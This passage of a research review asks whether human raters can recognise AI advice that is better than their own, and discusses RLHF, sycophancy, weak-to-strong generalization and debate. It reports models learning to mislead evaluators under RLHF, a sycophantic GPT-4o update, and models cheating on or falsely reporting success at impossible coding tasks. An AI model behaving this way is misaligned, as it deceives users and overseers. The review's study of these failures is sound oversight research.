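2. To know that an adviser is a moral expert, they would have to know that her advice on hard questions is reliably correct.
3. Anyone who can tell whether such advice is correct can also work out what to do, and so doesn't need the expert.
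4. Therefore, the people who need a moral expert can't tell who is one.

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, compares moral experts with experts in other fields. Two quantum physicists don't need to take each other's word about subatomic particles, because each knows enough to check what the other says. A layperson who takes a physicist's word is deferring, which means she adopts the conclusion because the physicist reached it, without being persuaded by the reasons herself. By deferring, she admits that she can't fully assess the evidence.

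The argument doesn't show that there are no moral experts, or that an AI couldn't be one. The credentials problem arises whenever the person asking knows much less than the person answering, whereas McGrath's demand for an independent check arises because moral questions are publicly controversial.

Its second and third premises are open to doubt. The third leaves out the possibility that the widow might recognise good advice that she would never have thought of. The second leaves out indirect evidence, such as how an adviser handles easier questions. Cholbi himself thinks most people know a fair amount about morality, for instance that there is a presumption against deceiving others and in favour of keeping promises. They can therefore reject an AI that casually tells the widow to lie to her other children about the loan. But a competent adviser would pass that test as easily as an outstanding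 one.

Cholbi also thinks an expert must do more than give correct advice. Suppose an adviser is always right but believes, as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy does, that moral knowledge can't be reduced to principles. She can tell the widow which features of the case matter, but she can't cite a rule that explains why, and the same feature might count the other way in the next case. Cholbi thinks other experts would find her reliable, but the people she advised wouldn't know how much confidence to have in her advice. An AI would be in a similar position if its good judgement came from patterns across many cases and it couldn't put those patterns into words.

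### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without being able to judge the disputed question. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

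Goldman's novice either has no opinion on the question or isn't willing to rely on the one he has. Raters usually have an opinion they rely on, and they mark an AI's answer by comparing it with their own. Goldman notes that scientists often assess their colleagues this way, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. This is reasonable among equals, but a rater who is much less able than the AI is a novice too and, unlike Goldman's novice, may not know it.

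If she did know it, she could begin with the AI's arguments. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice can't tell whether it is true, and such a statement can be in plain words. The widow understands "he will resent you for years if you refuse", but she can't check it. This is why Goldman thinks novices can seldom assess an expert's case directly. They may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth replies, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more. A language model's replies are nearly always quick and smooth, so these qualities are almost no help in judging whether it is right. Raters can learn more from claims they can look up, such as what interest rate on a family loan would draw the tax office's attention.

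Agreement from other experts is useful only in some circumstances. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and argues that their number adds nothing to his credibility. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the general principle behind this example is false and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail if the followers would have left the guru had he talked nonsense, because their loyalty would then be evidence in his favour. Copies of the same AI model don't agree through any such choice, so their agreement shows only that the model answers consistently.

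A more basic limitation of credentials is that they ultimately record agreement with whoever granted them. Goldman assumes that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that those authorities consider fundamental. Passing a professional examination is good evidence that an AI has met the examiners' standard, but it can't show that the AI has surpassed the examiners.

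Interests and biases are easier for an outsider to assess. The AI doesn't stand to inherit the widow's money, whereas her other children do. But its developer profits from answers that users like, and training on raters' preferences pushes the model towards such answers. The developer's interest could affect every answer the AI gives, whereas a human adviser's conflict of interest often affects only certain cases, which the widow can take to someone else.

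An AI can build a track record much faster than a person, because thousands of people can consult the same model in a week. But the record is less useful once the developer replaces the model, since the new one may judge differently. Someone must also decide what counts as success for practical advice, such as whether the people who took it ended up richer or were glad they took it.

Goldman presents his discussion as exploratory and doesn't claim that novices often have enough of this evidence. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and questions whether novices can reliably choose between experts at all. Most of the five kinds of evidence can show that an AI is a bad adviser, but only its track record, and perhaps its success in answering objections, could show that its judgement is better than its evaluators'.

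### Students who graded better students

Psychologists have tested whether less able people can recognise better work. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argue that doing something well often takes the same skills as telling whether anyone has done it well. They gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question test of standard written English. Some weeks later they invited back 17 students who had scored in the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter, and had each grade five other students' tests. The scores on those five tests covered the same range as the whole group's, so the weak students were mostly grading people who had done better than they had.

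Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between the grades each student gave and the true scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. Across the five tests, the grades weak students gave were wrong by a total of 17.4 questions, compared with 9.2 for the strong students.

All the graders then looked at their own tests again and re-estimated their rank. The strong students had assumed that everyone else found the test as easy as they did, and they raised their estimates after seeing that this was untrue. The weak students had scored at the 10th percentile on average, below about 90 per cent of students, but had put themselves at the 61st. They did not lower that estimate after reading several better tests.

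The best-known claim in this research, that incompetent people greatly overestimate themselves, has attracted serious statistical criticism. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* argues that the effect is an artefact. The usual analysis sorts people by their test scores, then compares their self-estimates with those same scores. Because the score is used in both steps, low scorers will tend to show large overestimates even if their self-estimates are random.

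Kruger and Dunning anticipated a related objection. They replied that an artefact of this kind should make the best students underestimate themselves about as much as the worst overestimate themselves, whereas the worst students' errors were much larger. Their own figures weaken this reply. On average, students in the grammar study placed their performance at the 68th percentile. If every student had guessed 68, the bottom quarter would have overestimated their rank by 58 points and the top quarter would have underestimated theirs by 21. The actual figures were 51 and 19. Students would produce nearly the same pattern if they tended to think themselves above average and had very little insight into their performance, whatever their ability.

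The grading result doesn't have this flaw, because it compares the grades students gave with other people's scores, not their own. It is the more relevant finding for testing an AI, but it comes from only 36 people, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The finding that weak students didn't revise their self-estimates is weaker still, since a modest change could easily go undetected in a group of 17. The weak students' correlation was also 0.37, not zero, so they recognised better work some of the time.

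The grammar study could measure recognition only because grammar questions have an answer key. For an earlier experiment on humour, Kruger and Dunning had to construct one. They asked eight professional comedians to rate 30 jokes, excluded one whose ratings didn't correlate positively with the others', and used the average of the remaining ratings as the standard. This was a normal way to make the standard more consistent, but it could have excluded a comedian with an exceptional sense of humour as easily as one with none. A developer who drops raters for disagreeing with the panel runs the same risk.

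Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, reviews later research on the "flawed evaluator". He argues that most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise themselves, so they fail to recognise both their own incompetence and others' genius and superior ideas. He adds that organisations may go wrong when they rely on the wisdom of crowds, because sometimes too few people can identify the best idea available. The evaluator who alone spotted the privacy risk was outvoted for this reason.

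### When recognising is easier than producing

Developers rely on the opposite idea, that a rater can recognise an answer better than any she could write. The grammar study isn't strong evidence against it. Students saw a sentence with a part underlined and chose whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four alternatives. They were therefore already being tested on recognising the right wording, so it isn't surprising that those who did badly on the test also graded others badly. In programming, by contrast, checking a program's output can be much easier than writing the program.

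Practical advice is sometimes just as easy to check. Suppose the AI points out that the son's bank already has first claim on the business's assets, so a loan from his mother would be repaid last if he went bankrupt. A rater who had never thought of this can check it with the knowledge she already has and see at once why it matters. The same is true when an answer suggests an option that nobody had considered, such as paying one of the son's suppliers directly, or catches a contradiction in the widow's plans.

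Other improvements are harder to recognise. The AI may have given the right weight to a consideration that every rater also mentioned, or left out a warning because it would frighten the widow without helping her. It may have correctly inferred from two remarks in her message that she has already decided and wants permission. A rater who lacks this sensitivity will think the AI was wrong to weigh the risks as it did, omit a standard warning and read so much into casual remarks.

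An explanation might help, but only if the rater can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. Raters are therefore likely to recognise better advice when it draws on checkable facts or overlooked options, but to have much more trouble when it is better because of weighing and perception, which are a large part of what people mean by good judgement.

### Blind ratings of AI moral advice

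In several experiments, people have compared moral advice from an AI with moral advice from humans without being told which was which. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 299 US adults rated GPT-4's explanations of why certain actions were or weren't wrong above those written by university students.

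Danica Dillion and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, between an AI's moral advice and a philosopher's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they first had 501 US adults rate moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people, and the adults rated the AI's slightly higher. They then had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The raters considered GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

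In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns. For their own study, they used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example so that it would imitate his style. Their first experiment included lay people, business students and 17 experts (clergy and academics working on ethics).

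Some participants rated single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale. The AI's average was 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, an effect size of d = 0.08, or 8 per cent of a standard deviation, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Others read both pieces of advice and picked the more useful one:

| Participants | How often they chose the AI's advice |
| --- | --- |
| Lay people | 59.6% |
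| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| Business students | 51.3% |
| All | 57% |

Only the results for lay people and for the whole sample were statistically significant. The experts' result matters most for the credentials problem, but only 11 experts made these choices, so the margin of error for their rate of choosing the AI runs from about a third to three quarters.

In a second experiment, with 642 lay participants, Meincke and colleagues varied what people knew about the source. Participants who read both answers without labels chose the AI's answer 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.8 per cent for those who saw accurate labels. The texts were identical, so the difference came from the labels. A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI 27.4 per cent of the time, but this figure isn't quite comparable because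 they answered a different question.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar penalty for answers that people think came from an AI. They showed 153 people answers to moral and non-moral dilemmas, written by humans or by two older GPT-3.5 models. Participants guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed more with the AI's answers in dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley (d = 0.49), and more with the humans' in non-moral cases (d = 0.58). But in every kind of dilemma, they agreed less with answers they guessed were an AI's. Hiding the source therefore makes ratings fairer, though raters who guess that an answer came from an AI may still penalise it.

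### Why a higher rating is not better judgement

Meincke and colleagues define the quality of advice as how useful people find it. This is sensible for studying whether people will accept AI advice, but it can't show whether they are right to. An AI can win approval by copying its raters' errors. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) notes that a system that did this in mathematics, for instance by repeating that division always makes a number smaller, would not be competent at mathematics.

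This could explain part of Garcia and colleagues' result. Participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed lives saved against lives lost. In the direct-harm dilemmas, the newer of the two models was even less likely than people to endorse sacrificing one person to save several. The preference for AI answers was statistically significant only for that model. Participants may have preferred its answers because they found the reasoning better or just because they liked the conclusions.

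Good writing is another possible explanation. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the AI's advantage in their experiment to its style. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its higher ratings. Meincke and colleagues reduced this problem by having the AI imitate Appiah's style, and the AI's lead in their study was small. They acknowledge that their participants still judged substance and delivery together.

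An equal rating is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the AI and the columnist advise equally well, or that one advises better in ways the raters can't see. We can tell which from the ratings only if we have some other reason to think the raters would notice the difference. The studies show that many readers don't find an AI's moral advice obviously worse than a professional ethicist's, which is notable for models as old as GPT-4, but they don't show which of the two had better judgement.

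### How an AI's reasons change people's minds

If raters can't assess a conclusion, one option is to ask the AI to explain it and see whether they are persuaded. Cholbi wants experts to give reasons, and arguments come first on Goldman's list. But persuasion is poor evidence that raters have recognised better judgement if people are also persuaded by reasons for bad answers.

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to moral answers that most of them would reject. They gave 165 participants 18 dilemmas, mostly about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. A control group answered without hearing other answers. Another group answered on a video call after hearing from several supposed participants, who were actors following a script. The rest answered after hearing recordings of a robotic voice that they believed was an AI.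 Some of them heard only an answer, while others also heard a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. The scripted answers contradicted generally accepted moral norms on 12 of the 18 dilemmas.

On the researchers' index, where a lower number means more conformity, the group that heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56 and the group that also heard its reasons scored 1.23, a large difference (d = 0.80). The group facing the human majority scored 1.12, which was not significantly different from the 1.23 for the group that heard the AI's reasons. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate difference between those two.

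Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the human-majority group, 56 per cent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, which suggests that people often went along with the majority to avoid standing out. Only 2.6 per cent differed in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that these participants had changed their minds, and suggest that the change may last. The private answers support the inference, but participants gave them during the session, so they can't show whether the change lasts.

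The dilemmas are artificial and informed people disagree about many of them, so participants who changed their answers didn't necessarily choose worse ones. But the researchers had chosen the answers before adding the reasons, and a sentence or two of reasoning made those answers much more influential. If raters come to approve of an AI's advice after reading its explanation, a developer can't tell from this whether they have understood something or only been persuaded. Research on AI persuasion adds to this concern.

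### Physicians and answers they could not improve

Asking experts to improve an answer is a stricter test than asking whether they like it, because they have to find a fault and fix it. OpenAI did this for *HealthBench* (2025), a set of 5,000 conversations about health for which physicians had written the criteria for a good reply. Physicians improved the answers they were given from the company's 2024 models but, on average, did not improve those from its April 2025 models.

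Physicians as a group could still describe what was missing from the newer models' answers, even if the individuals who edited those answers did not supply it. The best of these models earned only about 60 per cent of the available marks, which were for things that physicians had said a good answer should contain. The results therefore don't establish that the models had surpassed the physicians' ability to judge them. Some of the edits may also have been improvements that the criteria didn't reward. For example, a doctor might lose marks for cutting an answer by half so that a frightened patient would read to the end.

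## What happens when an AI is trained on ratings that share a blind spot?

Testing an AI against flawed ratings gives a misleading score without making the AI's judgement worse, but training it on those ratings changes the judgement itself.

### How training turns an error into a target

Suppose the small loan is the better advice in cases like the widow's, but the raters share a blind spot and 70 per cent of them prefer refusal. The reward model, which predicts raters' preferences, then scores refusal ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, higher than the loan. The model has predicted these raters correctly, and more comparisons from the same people would only make its estimate of the gap more precise.

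The last step of RLHF adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's starting behaviour, since it might otherwise drift into nonsense that happens to score well. If β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(lead / β).

With β = 0.2, refusal's lead multiplies its odds by about 69. A model that recommended the loan and refusal equally often before training recommends refusal 98.6 per cent of the time after it. Real training only approximates this, and the figure depends heavily on β. Still, raters who are split can easily produce a model that gives the same answer almost every time.

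This amplification is useful when the majority is right. If 70 per cent of the raters had chosen the loan, the same step would have produced a model that gave the better advice 98.6 per cent of the time. If the two groups of raters hold different but reasonable standards, neither group is wrong, yet nearly every widow gets the majority's advice.

A reward model also generalises, so it may learn that raters dislike answers that recommend lending to relatives, or that leave out a familiar warning, and apply this to cases no rater has seen. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites evidence from existing preference data that people more often prefer answers that match the user's views. It also describes a mathematical result by Shapira and colleagues that, to a first approximation, training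 amplifies this bias if answers that endorse the user's view get a higher learned reward, on average, than the model's other answers. Raters can therefore reject many flattering answers and still produce a more sycophantic model.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this problem. A rater has to reduce everything she values to a choice between A and B, and agreement with the user is simple enough to still come through in that choice. The paper doesn't test this claim experimentally, and its argument doesn't rule out other remedies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes preventing agreement with the user's stance from rising during training, while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. But a developer can't write such a constraint against a blind spot that nobody has noticed.

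### More raters with the same blind spot

If five raters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time. But raters with the same average can share a blind spot. Suppose each rater is right on 95 per cent of ordinary questions, which make up four fifths of the test, and on only 20 per cent of the rest, where a shared misconception misleads most of them. Each rater is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

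| How often the majority is right | One rater | Five raters | Twenty-five raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions, independent errors | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| All questions, shared blind spot | 80% | 81% | 80% |
| Only the questions in the blind spot | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

A single rater answers the blind-spot questions correctly one time in five, but a panel of twenty-five almost never does, because the raters who are wrong outvote the few who are right more reliably as the panel grows.

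This can happen even if developers don't collect twenty-five votes on each answer, because a reward model pools judgements from many similar cases. Thousands of single ratings can therefore work like a large panel.

### Which errors survive review?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for approval can also make the remaining errors harder to find. They illustrate the argument with examples but report no experiment of their own.

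One claim is that training a model for reviewers' approval concentrates its errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. For example, a model might make 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, of which reviewers catch 80 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. If training removes every error they catch, 16 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones remain. The reviewers caught 66 per cent of the original errors, but they would catch only 43 per cent of the remaining ones.

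This follows from the arithmetic and isn't necessarily bad news, since the model now makes 34 errors instead of 100. The more worrying possibility is that training creates new errors that look right. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Recent models can therefore produce work that looks finished when it isn't, but the tests caught these cases, so they aren't evidence that reviewers miss such work. Bowkis and colleagues also acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

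They also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", unlike those humans make. For example, an AI researcher might save a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. The example is plausible, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes get past reviewers. Their strangeness may also make some of them easier to notice.

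Bowkis and colleagues also claim that pieces of evidence add up to less when they share an assumption. If ten independent research papers each double the odds that a conclusion is true, together they multiply the odds by 1,024. If all ten rest entirely on one shared assumption, they may together only double the odds. The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows how strongly the evidence about a real AI's judgement is correlated. A developer might have good scores from raters, a second AI and users. If she chose the second AI because it matched the raters, and users like the same things raters do, she may have little more than one piece of evidence. They add that findings in a group can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, so checking them in pairs isn't enough.

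### Wrong answers that became more convincing

There is experimental evidence that training can make errors harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with answer keys that the evaluators didn't see. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

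For the reading task, the researchers trained the model using two reward models, one fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and the other to their general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, and this reward matched human verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts matched each other.

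For 250 questions per task, people then judged outputs produced before and after training. The 35 evaluators for the reading task had three minutes per answer. The ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code. None of them knew which version had produced an output, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

People's approval of the outputs rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

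| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These percentages cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase can't have come just from training removing the easy errors and leaving the hard ones. The wrong outputs had become more convincing.

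Before training, the reading model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Programs written after training were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, and some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8 per cent of the full official tests, yet it looked better than the untrained model's program for the same problem, which passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

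Wen and colleagues checked whether careless evaluators could explain the results. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. Depending on the experiment, 71 to 90 per cent of them made more errors on those outputs. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

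The models were small and are now old, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more of the errors. The experiment shows that ordinary training for approval can have this effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in today's leading systems. It also depended on an answer key, without which the developer would have seen only that people preferred the trained models.

### An update that users liked

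In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, because it made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

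The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It relied on the users' positive response and released the update, then began to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI later wrote that the testers had noticed a "blind spot" in its other evaluations, and it promised to let such concerns block a release even when its metrics look good. This is one company's account of its own mistake, and it can't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data because several things changed at once. It does show that users' approval and a developer's tests can be wrong in the same way.

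The episode is less alarming in one respect, because people noticed the problem, some before release. But GPT-4o's flattery was conspicuous. If an update had made the model slightly too quick to tell parents to refuse their children money, the testers might not have felt that anything was off.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how sycophantic AI advice affects people and how they rate it. They first gave 11 AI models questions and statements about personal situations. On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than humans did. One set came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51 per cent of these cases, although the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong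 in all of them. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI set to do one or the other. Those who talked to the endorsing AI were afterwards about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, than those who talked to the critical one. In messages participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who got endorsement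 apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of those who got criticism.

Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing AI more and were more willing to use it again, and some called it "objective" or "fair". A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward advice that made people less likely to apologise.

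Whether this made their conduct worse depends partly on who was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues use the Reddit verdicts as a baseline. A model that disagrees with Reddit may have better judgement, but this is a poor explanation of the overall pattern because the models also endorsed 47 per cent of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Some participants in the live experiment may have owed nobody an apology. But the researchers assigned endorsement or criticism at random, regardless of who was at fault, and participants still preferred endorsement.

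The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The participants were also judging advice about their own conduct, or conduct they imagined as their own. A paid rater who reads the widow's question has less reason to want endorsement but may have other biases. The findings therefore apply most directly to thumbs-up data, where the rater is usually the person who asked for the advice.

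### When a model outperforms its supervisor

A model trained on flawed judgements can nevertheless become more accurate than whoever supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by using a weak AI model in place of human raters. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They then compared the strong model with a version trained on the correct answers:

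share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the weak model's labels, "supervisor" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers. If these are 75, 60 and 90 per cent, the strong model has recovered half the gap between supervisor and ceiling.

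On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically closed about half the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's own performance when trained on correct labels. It closed nearly 80 per cent of the gap when the training also encouraged confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the weaker model. A strong model may already know a good deal about a task from its earlier training, so the labels may only need to show it which task to perform. This explanation is the best reason to hope that an AI could learn good judgement from people who don't have it.

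The results were much weaker for reward modelling, which here meant predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. This is the task closest to the training developers use to shape advice. The strong models also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, the strong model's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell.

Burns and colleagues also varied the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. The student became substantially more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but improved little on its supervisor when they followed a pattern it could easily reproduce. In the most extreme test, they added a sentence to every question stating the supervisor's opinion of the answer. This reduced the share of the gap that students recovered from about 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with ordinary training, and from about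 80 per cent to about 5 per cent with the method that encouraged confidence.

Recovery from random errors is weak evidence that a model would recover from errors that its raters share. Random errors have no pattern, so a model that learns a rule from the labels will tend to learn the correct one. But a blind spot follows a pattern, such as "advise old people against lending to their children". If the raters apply that rule consistently, it fits their ratings better than good judgement does.

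The experiment may even make recovery look too easy. In the main tests, larger students copied the weak model's errors less than smaller students did. But language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say. Human blind spots may therefore be much easier for those models to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

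Later theory has clarified when a strong model can outperform the weak model that trains it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model's quality limits the strong one, and that too much training makes the strong model fit the weak one's errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model can outperform the weak one by at least the amount they disagree. A developer can use this result to interpret an actual disagreement only if she has grounds for those assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues note that by 2026 AI agents were optimising the share of the gap recovered. Calculating that share still requires an answer key, even when agents do the research.

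### Training with fewer human labels

If raters' judgements carry the blind spot, developers might try to use fewer of them, as Burns and colleagues did in some experiments. They gave the strong model extra training on the text of ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred, and it recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. In an image task, they used models that had learned from pictures without labels. A supervisor with 56.6 per cent accuracy trained a student that reached 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent. Both experiments suggest that a model can gain useful knowledge without human ratings, but a supervisor still labelled examples to teach the model the final task.

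Another approach is to have an AI give the ratings. Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, does this, though Burns and colleagues note that it still begins with human feedback. The AI may also have picked up the same blind spot from the human writing it was trained on. For example, if nearly everything written about lending to relatives warns against it, an AI rater may favor answers that do the same.

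Developers can also train models on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over to advice. Bowkis and colleagues are doubtful. Models already write well, but training on human feedback may explain this better than transfer does, because people can judge writing reliably. They also point out that nobody can measure how well a skill has transferred to a task without some way to evaluate performance on that task. A model could become excellent at contract law and household budgets, both of which matter to the widow, without getting better at weighing her security against her son's future.

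### How training could remove the better answer

Suppose that, before this training, the model sometimes gives the widow a strange answer. It advises her to give her son £5,000 and tell him she doesn't want it back, instead of making a loan or refusing. It explains that a debt he can't pay would give him a reason to avoid her, and that she seems more afraid of losing him than of losing the money. Suppose also that this is the best advice anyone could give her.

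The raters expect a warning about money, but the answer tells an old woman to give some away. Most of them mark it down, and the reward model learns to give such answers low scores. The language model then produces them less often and eventually almost never, which leaves the raters little chance to change their minds.

Raters may be reasonable to reject answers that seem strange to them. AI systems do make strange mistakes, and if nine out of ten strange answers are bad, a rater who rejects them all will usually be right. Training on her ratings could improve the model's advice on average and still remove the one strange answer in ten that was better than her own. Rejecting every strange answer does more harm the more often the AI's judgement is better than its raters'.

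Testing the trained model with the same raters wouldn't reveal that its advice had got worse. In the earlier example with the small loan, the model at first gave the better advice half the time, and a randomly chosen rater agreed with it half the time. After training, it gave the better advice only 1.4 per cent of the time, but a randomly chosen rater agreed with it 69 per cent of the time. The developer would see a large improvement, because the model scores well when it copies the raters' errors. She would get much the same result if she used fresh cases, or new raters with the same blind spot.

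Other safeguards may share the problem. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgements enter at every stage, from selecting the training data to auditing the finished system. If the auditors share the raters' belief that good advice to a widow must begin with a warning, they will approve of a model that learned to begin with one.

A developer can at least keep a copy of the model from before the training and look for cases where the two versions' advice differs most. She could show both answers, unlabelled, to people who had no part in the ratings, and ask which they prefer and why. This would show her that the model had stopped suggesting a gift, and perhaps why the raters disliked that suggestion. To find out whether a gift was better advice, she would need evidence that doesn't come from the same opinions, such as how families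 fared after a gift, a loan or a refusal.

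## Do debate and assisted evaluation work when the standard is disputed?

It can take years to find out how families fared after a gift, a loan or a refusal, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to improve evaluation, such as giving raters help from an AI. A rater who can't assess the advice to the widow without help may do better if an AI points out flaws in it, breaks the assessment into smaller questions or argues the opposite case. Most experiments on these methods use questions with an answer key, which researchers need to measure whether the help made raters more accurate. The results therefore apply most directly to questions of fact.

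### Critique, decomposition and debate

In critique, an AI lists possible flaws in an answer, and the evaluator reads the list before judging. For example, the AI might point out that the advice to the widow leaves out the question of who else has lent her son money. The evaluator then doesn't have to think of the question herself, only to see why it matters and find out the answer.

A rater with a critic's help may still reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If she rejects bad advice because she dislikes one harmless sentence, she will accept the same advice once that sentence is gone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most experiments record whether judges reached the right verdict on a solution but not whether they found its actual error.

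Decomposition breaks a hard question into easier ones until a person can answer each of them, then uses those answers to answer the original one. This may produce more questions than anyone has time to answer.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids most of that work. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and attack the weakest steps in each other's arguments, so the judge rules only on the steps they still dispute. Suppose one AI says that written terms would protect the widow's £10,000, and the other replies that the bank has first claim on everything the business owns. If the first AI denies this, the second can quote the relevant clause from the bank's contract, and the judge can settle the point by reading it, even if she knows little about insolvency. Proponents of debate hope that false claims are harder to defend than true ones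 when an equally capable opponent is looking for the flaw.

All three methods assume that people judge the final small questions reliably, or at least make random errors that asking more people would correct. If the judges share a blind spot about one of these questions, a debater can win by steering the argument towards it.

### The question left at the end of the loan debate

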